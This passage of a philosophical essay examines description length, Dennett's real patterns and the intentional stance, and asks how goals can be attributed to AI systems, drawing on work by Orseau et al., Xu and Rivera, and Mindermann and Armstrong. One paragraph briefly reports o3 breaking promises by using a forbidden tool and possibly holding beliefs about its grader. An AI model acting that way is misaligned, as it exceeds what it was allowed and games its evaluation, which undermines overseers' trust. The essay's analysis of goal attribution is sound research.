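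Buckner leaves open whether these features are real properties that only a nonhuman kind of perception can detect, or artifacts of the way networks process data. An artifact can still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photo is a good sign of a bright light nearby, although nothing in the scene has the shape of the flare. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of artifacts to tell the two apart. They could start by changing the camera or the type of network, because a pattern that disappears after such a change probably isn't a property of the animals.

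The length of a feature's English description can't show whether the feature is a real property or an artifact, because either may lack a short English name. If a network uses one of these patterns to recognize cats, an accurate circuit-level account has to include it, whether or not it is an artifact. The explanation "It looks at the shape of the ears" would be much shorter and might predict the network's answers on ordinary photos almost as well, but it would fail on the altered ones.

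## Beliefs and goals as compressed descriptions of behavior

"Believes" and "wants" could themselves be gerrymandered, if the behavior they cover has nothing in common beyond the name. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test based on description length. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the "bit map", which lists every item in turn. Dennett argues that beliefs and desires pass this test, because people who attribute them can predict behavior with far less effort than it would take to track every neuron.

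Dennett calls predicting behavior from beliefs and goals the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. In the physical stance, the observer predicts the system's behavior from its material makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance lies between the two and relies on what the parts are for. A circuit-level account belongs to the design stance if it assigns functions to a network's components, and to the physical stance if it only describes the arithmetic.

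To make the test concrete, Dennett printed six "frames" of 900 dots each. One program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars. It also added random noise at several levels. A bit map of any frame takes 900 bits. For the cleanest frame, the description "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white" plus a short list of exceptions takes far fewer. For the noisiest, the list of exceptions is at least as long as the bit map, so describing the bars saves no bits.

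For the two frames with 25% noise, the result depends on the language. If noise flips a quarter of the dots at random, recording which ones takes about 730 bits, so knowing about the bars saves 170 bits. But the phrase about the rows has 51 characters, or 408 bits at eight bits each, bringing the total to about 1,138 bits. The pattern therefore fails the test in plain English text, even though people can see the bars. It passes in any language where specifying the bars takes fewer than 170 bits.

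Dennett assumes a suitable encoding and holds that a pattern exists whether or not anyone can find the description that reveals it. People see the bars because their visual systems detect edges. Someone who received the same dots as hexadecimal digits would probably not notice the pattern.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures. Dennett disagrees and compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which are useful abstract points that nobody expects to find by dissection. He illustrates the disagreement with a second set of frames, which he made by scattering black dots loosely around five columns and then repeatedly applying a filter that made small groups of dots adopt the majority color. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, although no step specified them. The same short description fits both sets of frames, so it doesn't show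 which process made them. Likewise, an account in terms of beliefs and goals can describe behavior accurately (behavioral faithfulness) without describing the process that produces it (explanatory faithfulness).

### How much error to accept

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise and so expects only 5% errors, but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both make money, and Jones may make more by placing more bets. Dennett thinks that both patterns are real and that the choice between them depends on practical matters such as how dangerous errors are and how much effort the observer can put in.

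Minimum description length leaves no choice about how to trade simplicity against accuracy, because it counts a bit of theory the same as a bit of correction. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) recasts Dennett's idea of real patterns in this form, since no brain could compute Kolmogorov complexity. Its example is the string 0110111001101110, where each wrong digit adds one bit to the length of a description. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits and gets 10 digits wrong, for 12 bits in total. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets 2 digits wrong, for 10 in total. Copying the string takes 16 bits, so the second description is the shortest of the three.

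These totals leave out the repeat instructions and charge one bit per wrong digit, which isn't enough to specify where the errors are. Specifying 2 positions among 16 takes about 7 bits, and specifying 10 takes about 13. Both totals then come to about 15 bits, so the lead almost disappears. The example also omits a better description, "Repeat 01101110 twice", which fits the string perfectly and takes 8 bits.

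Two mentalistic accounts can also compete with each other. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown attribute different beliefs to a woman called Ella. Both accounts are compact and predict well over the long run, but they differ on some of Ella's actions, including one of the most serious decisions of her life. Dennett argues that even after one prediction comes true, there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs she has, because each account allows for some errors.

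This conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to know an AI system's goals. Two accounts might predict a model's answers equally well on thousands of ordinary prompts but disagree about the one prompt on which it could do serious harm. Dennett grants that an observer with enough physical detail might have predicted Ella's decision. So a circuit-level account could be worth its length on the one dangerous prompt, even if the shorter accounts are good enough everywhere else.

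### Saving bits and saving work

Dennett's most ambitious example is a chess program built inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to one rule about their neighbors. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would occupy about 10^13 cells in the game. With cells a millimeter wide, the screen would be about three kilometers across. An observer who recognizes such a pattern as a chess player can predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

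Dennett calls the scale of compression "stupendous", but the observer mostly saves computation rather than bits. The starting position and the rule already reproduce every later state of the grid exactly, so adding "it is playing chess" doesn't shorten an exact description of the grid's history. The chess description can't replace the exact one either, because "rook takes queen" doesn't specify which cells are on without a dictionary from moves to cells.

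In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, Millhouse (2021) raises a related doubt about Dennett's general argument. Dennett noticed that high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones and took them to be compressed versions of the low-level data. Millhouse argues that the practice of data science complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for calling the patterns real. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, Millhouse also objects that compressibility alone leaves out the work of interpretation. Millhouse would instead ask how hard it is to interpret a system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting.

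The interpreting program for the chess player would read moves off the grid. If it were as long as a full record of the game, the chess would be in the program rather than the grid. o3's broken promises are easy to interpret when the data consists of outputs, since a reader can tell whether the model used the forbidden tool. A program that found the belief about the grader in o3's activations might be very long, and under Millhouse's proposal that length would count against the claim that the belief is there.

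High-level patterns can also be defended without relying on compression. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers a small box of fluid. A complete description of its atoms takes about 6 × 10^24 numbers. Fluid dynamics replaces these numbers with a few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature, from which nobody could recover the original description. Wallace counts the fluid as real because the theory that mentions it explains a lot and predicts reliably.

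Physicists have also derived much of fluid dynamics from the behavior of atoms. By contrast, Wallace describes the reduction of cognition to physics as aspirational, with only "suggestive fragments" so far. Explanations of AI systems in terms of beliefs and goals are closer to the case of cognition. They may predict behavior well enough to be useful, but nobody has derived them from a network's arithmetic the way physicists derive viscosity.

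### Real on which machine?

For any finite data, there is some machine that can compress it, as Müller's rigged machine compresses its million coin tosses. So on Dennett's definition, every frame has a real pattern on some machine, including the frame that noise has ruined. Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, says that Dennett either did not notice this problem or chose not to address it.

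A footnote in *Real Patterns* comes close to an answer. Someone might name the six frames A to F and send each frame as one letter. Dennett objects that the names must belong to a general system, and that a system with a name for every possible frame of 900 dots needs names of up to 900 bits. This rules out a list of six names but not a machine like Müller's, which can describe every frame and still gives one of them a one-bit name.

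Petersen offers several replies. One is to follow a standard textbook's recommendation and insist on a small machine, which has no room for hidden data. Petersen also compares compressibility to velocity, which is always relative to a frame of reference. People usually don't state the frame because they all mean the surface of the earth, and Petersen thinks they can take human "hardware" for granted in the same way.

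The comparison with velocity works only when everyone agrees on the frame of reference. A car going 60 miles an hour is faster than a truck going 40, but relative to a bus going 55 in the same direction, the car moves at 5 and the truck at 15, so the truck has the higher speed. People who disagree over mentalistic and circuit-level accounts are partly disagreeing about which frame to use.

Petersen's argument about human hardware is better. Members of a species have similar brains, and creatures that can't compress the things that matter to them tend not to survive. This is a good reason to expect mental terms to fit people and other animals, whose behavior human ancestors had to predict, but a weaker reason to expect them to fit a language model. A model trained on human writing may still behave enough like people for the terms to fit it too.

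### When the noise changes

McAllister (2026) objects in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that compression depends on noise as well as on the pattern. The structure that causes a pattern can stay the same while other influences change, and then a different pattern may compress the data best.

Suppose a system follows the rule of alternating between yes and no, and other influences flip 10% of its 1,000 answers at random. The description "It alternates" leaves about 469 bits of corrections, while "It always answers yes" is right only half the time and doesn't shorten the record. Now suppose the other influences instead turn 80% of the noes into yeses and leave the yeses alone, so the record contains 900 yeses. The system still follows the same rule, but "It always answers yes" now ranks higher, because it leaves about 469 bits of corrections and "It alternates" leaves about 971.

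A more detailed account can recover the rule in this example. All the exceptions to alternation fall on the 500 answers that should have been no, so "It alternates, but most of its noes become yeses" leaves only 361 bits to specify which ones. But if the influences turned every no into a yes, the record would contain no trace of the rule. Researchers who want to know what causes a system's behavior therefore need to vary the other influences, since a description of one record may be short because of them.

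McAllister doesn't think that successful prediction separates real patterns from bogus ones either. Any dataset is the sum of any given pattern and a suitable remainder, so every pattern is present in new data at some level of noise. Calling a pattern unreal because its noise level rose would require a threshold, and McAllister considers any threshold arbitrary. McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, because the world causes a whole dataset and must therefore cause each part that adds up to it.

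That last step is doubtful. One can write the heights of the sea surface as the heights of the buildings on a street plus a remainder. The remainder then contains the same building heights with a minus sign, so the two cancel, and nothing in the ocean has to cause either of them. But McAllister's criticism of compression doesn't depend on this step and still applies if only some patterns are real. According to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Dennett had planned to answer each chapter of the book that includes McAllister's, but died before doing so.

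### Patterns that add nothing

A dataset can contain many overlapping patterns, and a criterion that accepts them all doesn't help much in choosing between explanations. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross therefore wanted to count as real only the patterns that a complete description of the data requires. Suñé and Martínez show in *Real patterns and indispensability* that Ladyman and Ross's definition doesn't achieve this, and they propose another that uses conditional complexity.

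Their test case starts with three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes each. The dataset D is the sequence A1, A2, A3 written out twice, so it is 1,200 megabytes long but has a complexity of about 600 megabytes. A1 is a real pattern in D, since anyone who has it needs only about 400 megabytes more to reproduce D. A second pattern, Q, is A1 followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. Q helps just as much as A1, though the noise is useless. But Ladyman and Ross's definition, in Suñé and Martínez's simplified version, disqualifies a pattern only if a simpler one reproduces D completely. No pattern simpler than Q can do that, so Q counts as real.

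Under the new definition, a pattern Q that carries information about D is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P), and K(P) < K(Q).

The first condition means that Q doesn't help someone who already has P, and the second means that P is simpler than Q. A1 makes the padded Q dispensable because A1 is equally informative and half as complex. It doesn't make A2 dispensable, because A2 describes a different part of D. A pattern is real if it is indispensable for at least one dataset.

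A circuit-level account of an AI system makes a mentalistic account dispensable only if it implies everything the mentalistic account predicts about the data and is also simpler. Which account is simpler can depend on the vocabulary. In the invented comparison of two-part codes, the mentalistic account took fewer bits to state when mental terms were primitive, and the circuit-level account took fewer when circuit terms were. If those were the shortest possible versions of each account, the circuit-level account could make the mentalistic one dispensable only when circuit terms were primitive.

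Suñé and Martínez respond to worries about the choice of machine by picking a small one and pointing out that translating between machines adds only a constant to the description length. Their program for rebuilding D from all three strings takes about 54 bytes, which is negligible next to 600 megabytes but longer than many explanations. They also concede that anyone can make a random string "real" by writing it down twice and calling the result a dataset. They therefore restrict the definition to data from genuine empirical research, but leave open what counts as genuine.

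### Agents and devices

Dennett's criterion tests one pattern at a time against the bit map. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the intentional and physical stances directly and calculates the probability that a system is an agent. It defines a device as anything described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent as anything described by a goal it pursues. The same system can be described both ways.

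They begin with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the claim that it "wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "Keep the temperature close to the setting". The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network is purely reactive, meaning it chooses moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of weights, while "It wants to win at the game of Go" takes one line.

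The calculation uses a mixture, or weighted average, for each kind of description. The device mixture M_d takes every device d under consideration, finds the probability that d gives to the system's outputs for the inputs it received, multiplies it by a prior weight w_d, and adds up the results:

M_d = Σ w_d × d(outputs | inputs).

The goal mixture M_g does the same for every goal u:

M_g = Σ w_u × π_u(outputs | inputs).

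Here π_u is the behavior expected of an agent that pursues u. Finding it requires planning, which means solving the Bellman equation. This equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what can follow, with later rewards counting for less. The solution gives the best actions in each situation. The agent takes one of these with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, so it may make mistakes.

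Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε. If an agent has four possible actions, exactly one of which is best at each step, then ten correct steps in a row have probability 1/11. A particular ten-step sequence with one mistake has probability 1/330, so the first mistake adds about 4.9 bits to the code length.

With equal prior odds for the two kinds of description, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | inputs, outputs) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

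This is a comparison of description lengths. If the goal mixture encodes the outputs in *n* fewer bits than the device mixture, the odds that the system is an agent are 2^*n* to 1. A 10-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1.

### Four balloons

The experiments take place in a gridworld, a small map of square cells with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right. The researchers can choose its moves themselves, so they are asking only which description fits the moves best.

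There are four possible goals, one for each balloon, with equal weight. A device's only inputs are the contents of the cell in front of it (a wall, empty space or one of the balloons) and its own last move, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 situations. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each situation, so there are 4^24 such devices, or more than 10^14.

Rather than choosing one of these in advance, the device mixture learns from what the triangle has done in each situation so far. The first time a situation occurs, each move has probability 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8. Five identical moves have a combined probability of 1/56 and take about 5.8 bits, compared with 10 bits in a plain list.

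The table gives the code lengths that Orseau and colleagues report, converted to bits, and the resulting probability that the triangle is an agent.

| Trajectory | Device mixture | Goal mixture | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 bits | 54.1 bits | 0.00 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 bits | 16.3 bits | 1.00 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 bits | 103.9 bits | 1.00 |
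| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 29.0 bits | 65.7 bits | 0.00 |
| Changing goals on the way | 93.0 bits | 43.7 bits | 1.00 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 bits | 207.9 bits | 0.08 |

(For the trajectory that turns at walls, the paper gives a more exact probability of about 3 in 100 million, while its own code lengths imply about 9 in a trillion. The triangle is a device either way.)

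Most of these results match what an onlooker would say. Even the slow route to the blue balloon looks purposeful, because the balloon is hard to reach and a purely reactive rule would seldom get there. The result for the random trajectory is less satisfactory. A plain list of its 100 moves takes 200 bits, so neither mixture compresses it and neither describes a real pattern in Dennett's sense. The formula still assigns a 92% probability to the triangle being a device, because agents and devices are the only options it includes.

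The trajectory with a change of goals shows how much the ranking depends on what the mental vocabulary contains. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the goal mixture needs 132.9 bits to describe the triangle's moves, about 40 more than the device mixture, so the triangle is classified as a device. When Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the goal mixture needs only 43.7 bits for the same moves, and the triangle is classified as an agent.

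A similar addition might change the result for the triangle that turns at walls. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls", but the only goals available are the four balloons. Adding more goals is also risky, because one can always define a goal of doing exactly what the system does.

### Who pays for the planning

Predicting the triangle's moves from "It wants the magenta balloon" requires knowing the map and calculating the best route. Orseau and colleagues solve the planning problem separately for each goal, and the solution adds nothing to the goal mixture's description length. Specifying a goal takes 2 bits, enough to pick one balloon out of four.

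The goal mixture's description is shorter than the device mixture's by 9.9 bits on the straight route to the magenta balloon, 16.6 bits on the slow route to the blue one and 49.3 bits on the trajectory with a change of goals. No ordinary programming language could express the map and a route planner in 49 bits. If the goal mixture's description length included them on each trajectory, the triangle would count as a device every time. The device mixture's description length also omits some things, the division into 24 situations and the method of learning from them, and a fair comparison would include those as well.

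In the general version of the method, the devices include every program, and each has weight 2^−*n*, where *n* is the program's length in bits, as in Solomonoff's method of prediction. Goals can be weighted in the same way. Let *c* be the length of a program that takes any goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do, with any information about the environment that this requires counted in the length. Orseau and colleagues call such a program an interpreter for agents.

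1. Take an agent whose goal takes *m* bits to state. It contributes to the goal mixture with weight 2^−*m*.
2. Put the interpreter in front of the goal. The result is a program of *c* + *m* bits that turns inputs into outputs, so it is a device.
3. This device predicts exactly the same behavior as the agent, and its weight is 2^−*c* times as large.
4. The same holds for every goal, so M_d is at least 2^−*c* × M_g, and the goal mixture can never lead by more than *c* bits.

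The argument repeats the proof of the invariance theorem, with a planner as the interpreter. However long the system's behavior continues, describing an agent as a device takes at most *c* more bits than describing it by its goals, where *c* is the length of the planner. If the goal mixture must also include the *c* bits for its planner, its maximum advantage over the device description falls to zero, and the probability that a system is an agent can never exceed one half.

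So the ranking depends on whether the planner's length counts toward each explanation. If planning is a primitive operation that needs no definition, an explanation that cites a short goal can be shorter than its rivals by up to *c* bits. If each explanation must include its own planner, describing a system as an agent saves no bits over describing it as a device that plans.

Penalizing computing time makes the imbalance worse. Orseau and colleagues consider using the speed prior for devices, which penalizes programs that run for a long time. A device that contains a planner is then penalized for both the planner's length and its running time, while an agent still uses the Bellman equation without penalty. The extra penalty no longer has a fixed limit, because harder planning problems take longer. If every device can also be represented as an agent, they warn, "everything may look like an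 agent".

As a remedy, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing goals more heavily, for example with a weight of 2^−2*m* instead of 2^−*m*, so that a goal of *m* bits counts as 2*m* bits. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the interpreter takes 500 bits and running it adds a penalty of 40 bits. With a 60-bit goal, the agent now totals 120 bits and the equivalent device 600. With a 1,000-bit goal, the agent totals 2,000 bits and the device 1,540. The totals are equal when the goal takes 540 bits, the same as the interpreter and its penalty combined. The heavier penalty therefore makes systems with complicated goals look more like devices but hardly affects those with simple goals. Orseau and colleagues do not test the factor of two in the gridworld.

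It can be reasonable to leave the planner's length out of the count if many accounts share it. If a 500-bit planner is used for only one straight trip to a balloon, the goal-based account loses its 9.9-bit advantage. Spread over 51 similar trips, the planner adds less than 9.9 bits to each, and the goal-based account is shorter again. This gives some support to Dennett's defense of the intentional stance, since people use the same assumptions about rational action to predict almost everyone they meet.

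But a planner that works for people may not work for a particular AI system. An observer who plays Go badly can't predict AlphaGo's moves from the goal of winning. An observer who could calculate perfect play would also get some moves wrong, because the network doesn't play perfectly. To predict the moves well, the observer needs a planner with the network's strengths and weaknesses, and the shortest such planner may be the network itself. If so, the length of the mentalistic account has to include the length of the network.

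### Replacing programs with sampled goals

Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a measure that is easier to calculate in larger systems. Instead of assigning weights to programs, they compare two ways of drawing a policy, a rule that gives the system's action in each situation. One is to pick a policy uniformly at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy is more goal-directed if the second method is more likely to produce it than the first:

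G = P(policy | drawn by way of a reward) / P(policy | drawn uniformly).

In their first experiment, each environment has 10 states and 4 actions. There are 4^10 deterministic policies, or about a million, so specifying one takes 20 bits if all are equally likely. If the second method produced a policy once in 1,000 draws, specifying it would take about 10 bits, and G would be about 1,000. G again measures the saving from describing the policy in terms of goals, which here would be about 10 bits.

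Xu and Rivera use a classifier's odds to estimate G instead of calculating these probabilities. They generated 10,000 random environments, solved half of them, gave the other half random policies, and trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most informative feature was whether a policy stays in the same state forever. Policies that scored as more goal-directed did this less often and kept more states within reach.

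A stricter version of the measure compares ordinary random rewards with sparse ones, which are close to zero almost everywhere. Policies for sparse rewards should need to look further ahead. But whether a reward is sparse depends on how one divides the world into states. In a gridworld of 100 cells, a reward for being anywhere in a 50-cell room covers half the states when each cell is a state. If the whole room counts as one state and the other 50 cells remain separate, the same reward covers one state in 51.

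The measure thus removes the need to choose a programming language for goals, but someone still has to choose the states and the distribution of rewards. Planning also still adds nothing to the description length, because the second method solves each environment without counting the length of the solver.

For language models, Xu and Rivera use a looser analogy. They trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on math problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or word fragment), and others on only one random token per text, as a stand-in for a sparse reward. A classifier trained on the models' activations could tell the two kinds apart, including when the models were trained on a different set of math problems. It placed copies that received feedback on ten tokens between the two. The classifier detects how densely a model received feedback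 in training, but a model trained on one token per text needn't have a goal, and one trained on every token may have several.

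## When the shortest attribution of goals is the wrong one

Even after we decide that a system has goals, a preference for short descriptions is a poor guide to which goals it has, because opposite goals can explain the same behavior in almost the same number of bits. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer a person's goals from their choices. They also argue for the stronger claim that the shortest explanations of what a person wants are absurd.

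People make mistakes, so their behavior reflects both what they want and how well they pursue it. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore split a person's policy π into two parts. The reward function R represents the goal by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p, which includes all the person's skill and biases, turns any reward function into a policy. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

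Behavior alone doesn't rule out any goal. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

### Five explanations of a midnight snack

Suppose someone who can choose between fruit and cake takes fruit in the morning, fruit at noon and cake at midnight. Most people would say that this person wants to eat healthily but loses self-control at night. The table shows this sensible pair and four others. Three of them are the pairs that Mindermann and Armstrong call degenerate, and the last is the sensible pair with both halves negated. (Negating a planner means that it treats every reward as its opposite.)

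| Pair | Reward in the morning | Reward at noon | Reward at midnight | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | fruit 1, cake 0 | fruit 1, cake 0 | fruit 1, cake 0 | Highest reward by day, lowest at midnight |
| Planner ignores its reward | fruit 0, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake 0 | Fruit, fruit, cake, whatever the reward |
| Greedy planner, rewarded for following the policy | fruit 1, cake 0 | fruit 1, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake 1 | Highest reward |
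| Double negative of the greedy pair | fruit −1, cake 0 | fruit −1, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake −1 | Lowest reward |
| Sensible pair, both halves negated | fruit −1, cake 0 | fruit −1, cake 0 | fruit −1, cake 0 | Lowest reward by day, highest at midnight |

All five produce fruit, fruit, cake, but they imply very different ways to help the person. Under the sensible pair, a helper should hide the cake at midnight. Under the greedy pair, the person's choices are already perfect. Under the double negative, every choice is a mistake, and under the last pair, the helper should serve cake at every meal.

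A helper who can't tell these goals apart risks doing badly whatever they do. Regret is the best achievable reward minus the reward that a course of action earns. A helper who serves fruit all three times has a regret of 0 if the person wants to be healthy and 3 if the person wants the opposite. Serving fruit twice and cake once gives regrets of 1 and 2. The two regrets always add up to 3, the gap between the best and worst outcomes, so at least one of them is at least half that gap. The general result, which Mindermann and Armstrong take from Tom Everitt and colleagues, is that for any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the worst possible. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2018 reviewers saw little new in this step and thought that the paper's main contribution was to show that simplicity doesn't help.

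### How short the degenerate pairs are

A preference for simplicity usually rescues learning from results like this, because most of the hypotheses that fit the data are complicated. Mindermann and Armstrong show that the degenerate pairs are not. They start from six basic operations, each of which should take only a short program:

1. Attach a reward of zero to a planner.
2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward.
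3. Apply a pair's planner to its reward, which gives the policy.
4. Negate both halves of a pair.
5. Turn a policy into the planner that always returns it.
6. Turn a policy into the reward for following it.

Operations 3, 5 and 1, in that order, convert any pair into the one whose planner ignores its reward. Operations 3, 6 and 2 convert it into the greedy pair, and adding operation 4 gives the double negative. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these three conversions, nor operation 4 by itself, ever adds more than *c* bits to the Kolmogorov complexity of a pair. In symbols, for every pair (p, R) and each of the four conversions F,

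K(F(p, R)) − K(p, R) ≤ c.

Proposition 3 is the informal claim that, in a reasonable language, degenerate pairs are among the shortest that fit a human policy. Proposition 7 makes this exact. Converting the shortest pair compatible with the policy into a degenerate one preserves the fit and adds at most *c* bits, so each degenerate pair is within *c* bits of the minimum.

Proposition 4 concerns the pair with the opposite goal, formed by negating both halves of the sensible pair. Negation adds at most *c* bits, and negating again restores the original, so the two pairs' lengths differ by at most *c*. Length therefore hardly distinguishes a person who wants to be healthy and sometimes fails from one who wants to be unhealthy and usually fails.

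As an invented example, suppose *c* is 200 bits and the shortest compatible pair takes 5,000. The degenerate pairs then take at most 5,200. If the sensible pair takes 9,000 bits, each degenerate pair is at least 3,800 bits shorter, and the sensible pair's negation takes between 8,800 and 9,200. The propositions are also true if the sensible pair is itself the 5,000-bit minimum, in which case no degenerate pair is shorter.

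Other measures of simplicity give similar results. In an appendix to the paper's 2017 version, Mindermann and Armstrong add a penalty for running time. A planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy itself, so the penalty doesn't count against it. The greedy pair is slower because its planner must run the policy once for each possible action, but a planner that can read the reward's source code could find the policy there and run it only once. Limiting the complexity of just the reward or just the planner doesn't help either, since a reward of zero and a greedy planner are both as simple as possible. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows mixtures, such as a planner that ignores its reward by day and is greedy at midnight.

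### Which languages are reasonable

Mindermann and Armstrong concede that their theorem is false in some languages. One could construct a language that encodes the sensible pair as "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long description, much as Müller designed a machine to print one string. The definition of c-reasonable excludes this language unless *c* is huge, because negating the sensible pair would add an enormous number of bits.

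The definition allows a language that has a single word for the sensible pair and lets that word appear in longer expressions. "The sensible pair, negated" then takes a few more bits than the word alone, and so does "a planner that does whatever the sensible pair does, with a reward of zero". This language is c-reasonable for about the same *c* as the language it extends. Propositions 3, 4 and 7 are all true in it, yet the sensible pair has the shortest description. A language with a rich enough mental vocabulary could work in much the same way.

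So the propositions don't establish that the shortest attribution of goals is the wrong one. That conclusion also requires Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture that, in a reasonable language, the sensible pair is not close to the minimum. "Reasonable" has to mean more than c-reasonable, because the language with the extra word is c-reasonable and makes the conjecture false. It would have to exclude languages that already contain human judgments about what people want. Mindermann and Armstrong say only that *c* should be a number "that we feel is intuitively low enough", which doesn't exclude them. The conjecture therefore depends on the choice of vocabulary much more than the three propositions do.

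They still depend partly on the choice of language, because the language affects the size of *c*. Between two languages, *c* can differ by up to the sum of their translation constants. The same NeurIPS reviewer complained that the draft gave no upper limit for its constant, although the number of pairs that count as simplest grows exponentially with that constant. The published paper gives no limit either, but it points out that the greedy planner needs little more than a loop that compares rewards. If an interpreter for all of binary lambda calculus fits in 232 bits, a few hundred bits seems a fair guess for *c* in a small language.

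If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a difference of a few hundred bits is still far from a tie, since a difference of only 20 bits makes the shorter pair about a million times as likely. But the choice of language can determine whether the sensible pair or its negation is shorter, because each is the negation of the other, just as "green" and "grue" can each be defined in terms of the other.

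### Is the sensible pair longer than it needs to be?

Mindermann and Armstrong support their conjecture with three arguments, which they call mostly qualitative. First, human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to capture every such detail. Second, judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of questions, so choosing one pair requires information that isn't in the behavior. Third, people have tried for thousands of years to derive human goals from behavior without finding a simple method.

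The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that all three arguments also apply to physics, so if they defeated Occam's razor, they would defeat it there too. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. In one degenerate alternative, the initial conditions are empty and the only law is that these events happen. In another, the initial conditions contain all the events and the laws do nothing. Both are at most slightly longer than the shortest correct theory, because they can use that theory to generate the events. The true laws are also complicated, they contain information that the events don't, and physicists haven't finished finding them.

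Kokotajlo also pointed out that a long description may still be the shortest one available. Perhaps the shortest program that generates a person's behavior applies the sensible planner to the sensible reward. A program for a degenerate pair would then be slightly longer, because it would contain the sensible pair plus a wrapper around it.

Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding the policy, and that splitting the policy into goals and rationality is a separate step. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could solve their problem, but someone trying to learn a person's goals would still have to decide how to interpret the behavior. Kokotajlo answered that physicists need their split as well, to work out what would have happened if conditions had been different.

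Kokotajlo is right on the narrow point that being within *c* bits of the minimum can't make a degenerate explanation acceptable, since degenerate explanations in physics are equally close. But the sensible split is more likely to be the shortest generator in physics than in human behavior. Physicists see the same laws at work from many different initial conditions, which is good evidence that the world can be described compactly as laws plus initial conditions. An observer sees a person's planner working with only one reward function, and nobody has shown that the brain contains a separate planner and reward. Kokotajlo also doubts that the shortest account of human behavior would divide neatly into these two parts, and suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient for other reasons.

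The argument from information is weaker than it looks. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses it using entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify something uncertain:

H(R, p) > H(π).

If the five snack pairs were equally likely, the entropy of the policy would be zero, because all five produce the same policy, and the entropy of the pair would be log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Those 2.3 bits measure how uncertain we remain about the pair once we know the behavior. This doesn't show that the sensible pair is longer than the others, since picking out a degenerate pair also takes 2.3 bits.

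Armstrong's best argument concerns biases. The sensible pair determines how much reward each choice loses, which is 0 in the morning, 0 at noon and 1 at midnight. Its description must therefore be long enough to produce both the behavior and this list of losses. The degenerate pairs give the same loss every time, either 0 or 1. If the list is still complicated once the behavior is known, the sensible pair's description must be longer than the policy's, and probably longer than the degenerate pairs'.

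Kokotajlo replied that this argument is circular. If the shortest program for the behavior already contains the sensible pair, calculating the losses takes only a few extra bits. Armstrong granted that this was possible but took the long failure to find a simple derivation as evidence against it. That evidence is weak, because nobody has the shortest program for any person's behavior, and no general method can find it. The conjecture remains plausible for people, but Mindermann and Armstrong have proved only the three propositions.

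### Theory of mind as free background

Most people would readily choose the sensible explanation of the midnight snack. Armstrong attributes this to a shared theory of mind, a set of largely unconscious assumptions about how goals lead to behavior. The split into goals and biases is simple given those assumptions but complicated without them, and it always feels simple because nobody can easily set them aside. In terms of conditional complexity, K(sensible pair | behavior, theory of mind) may be small even if K(sensible pair | behavior) is large.

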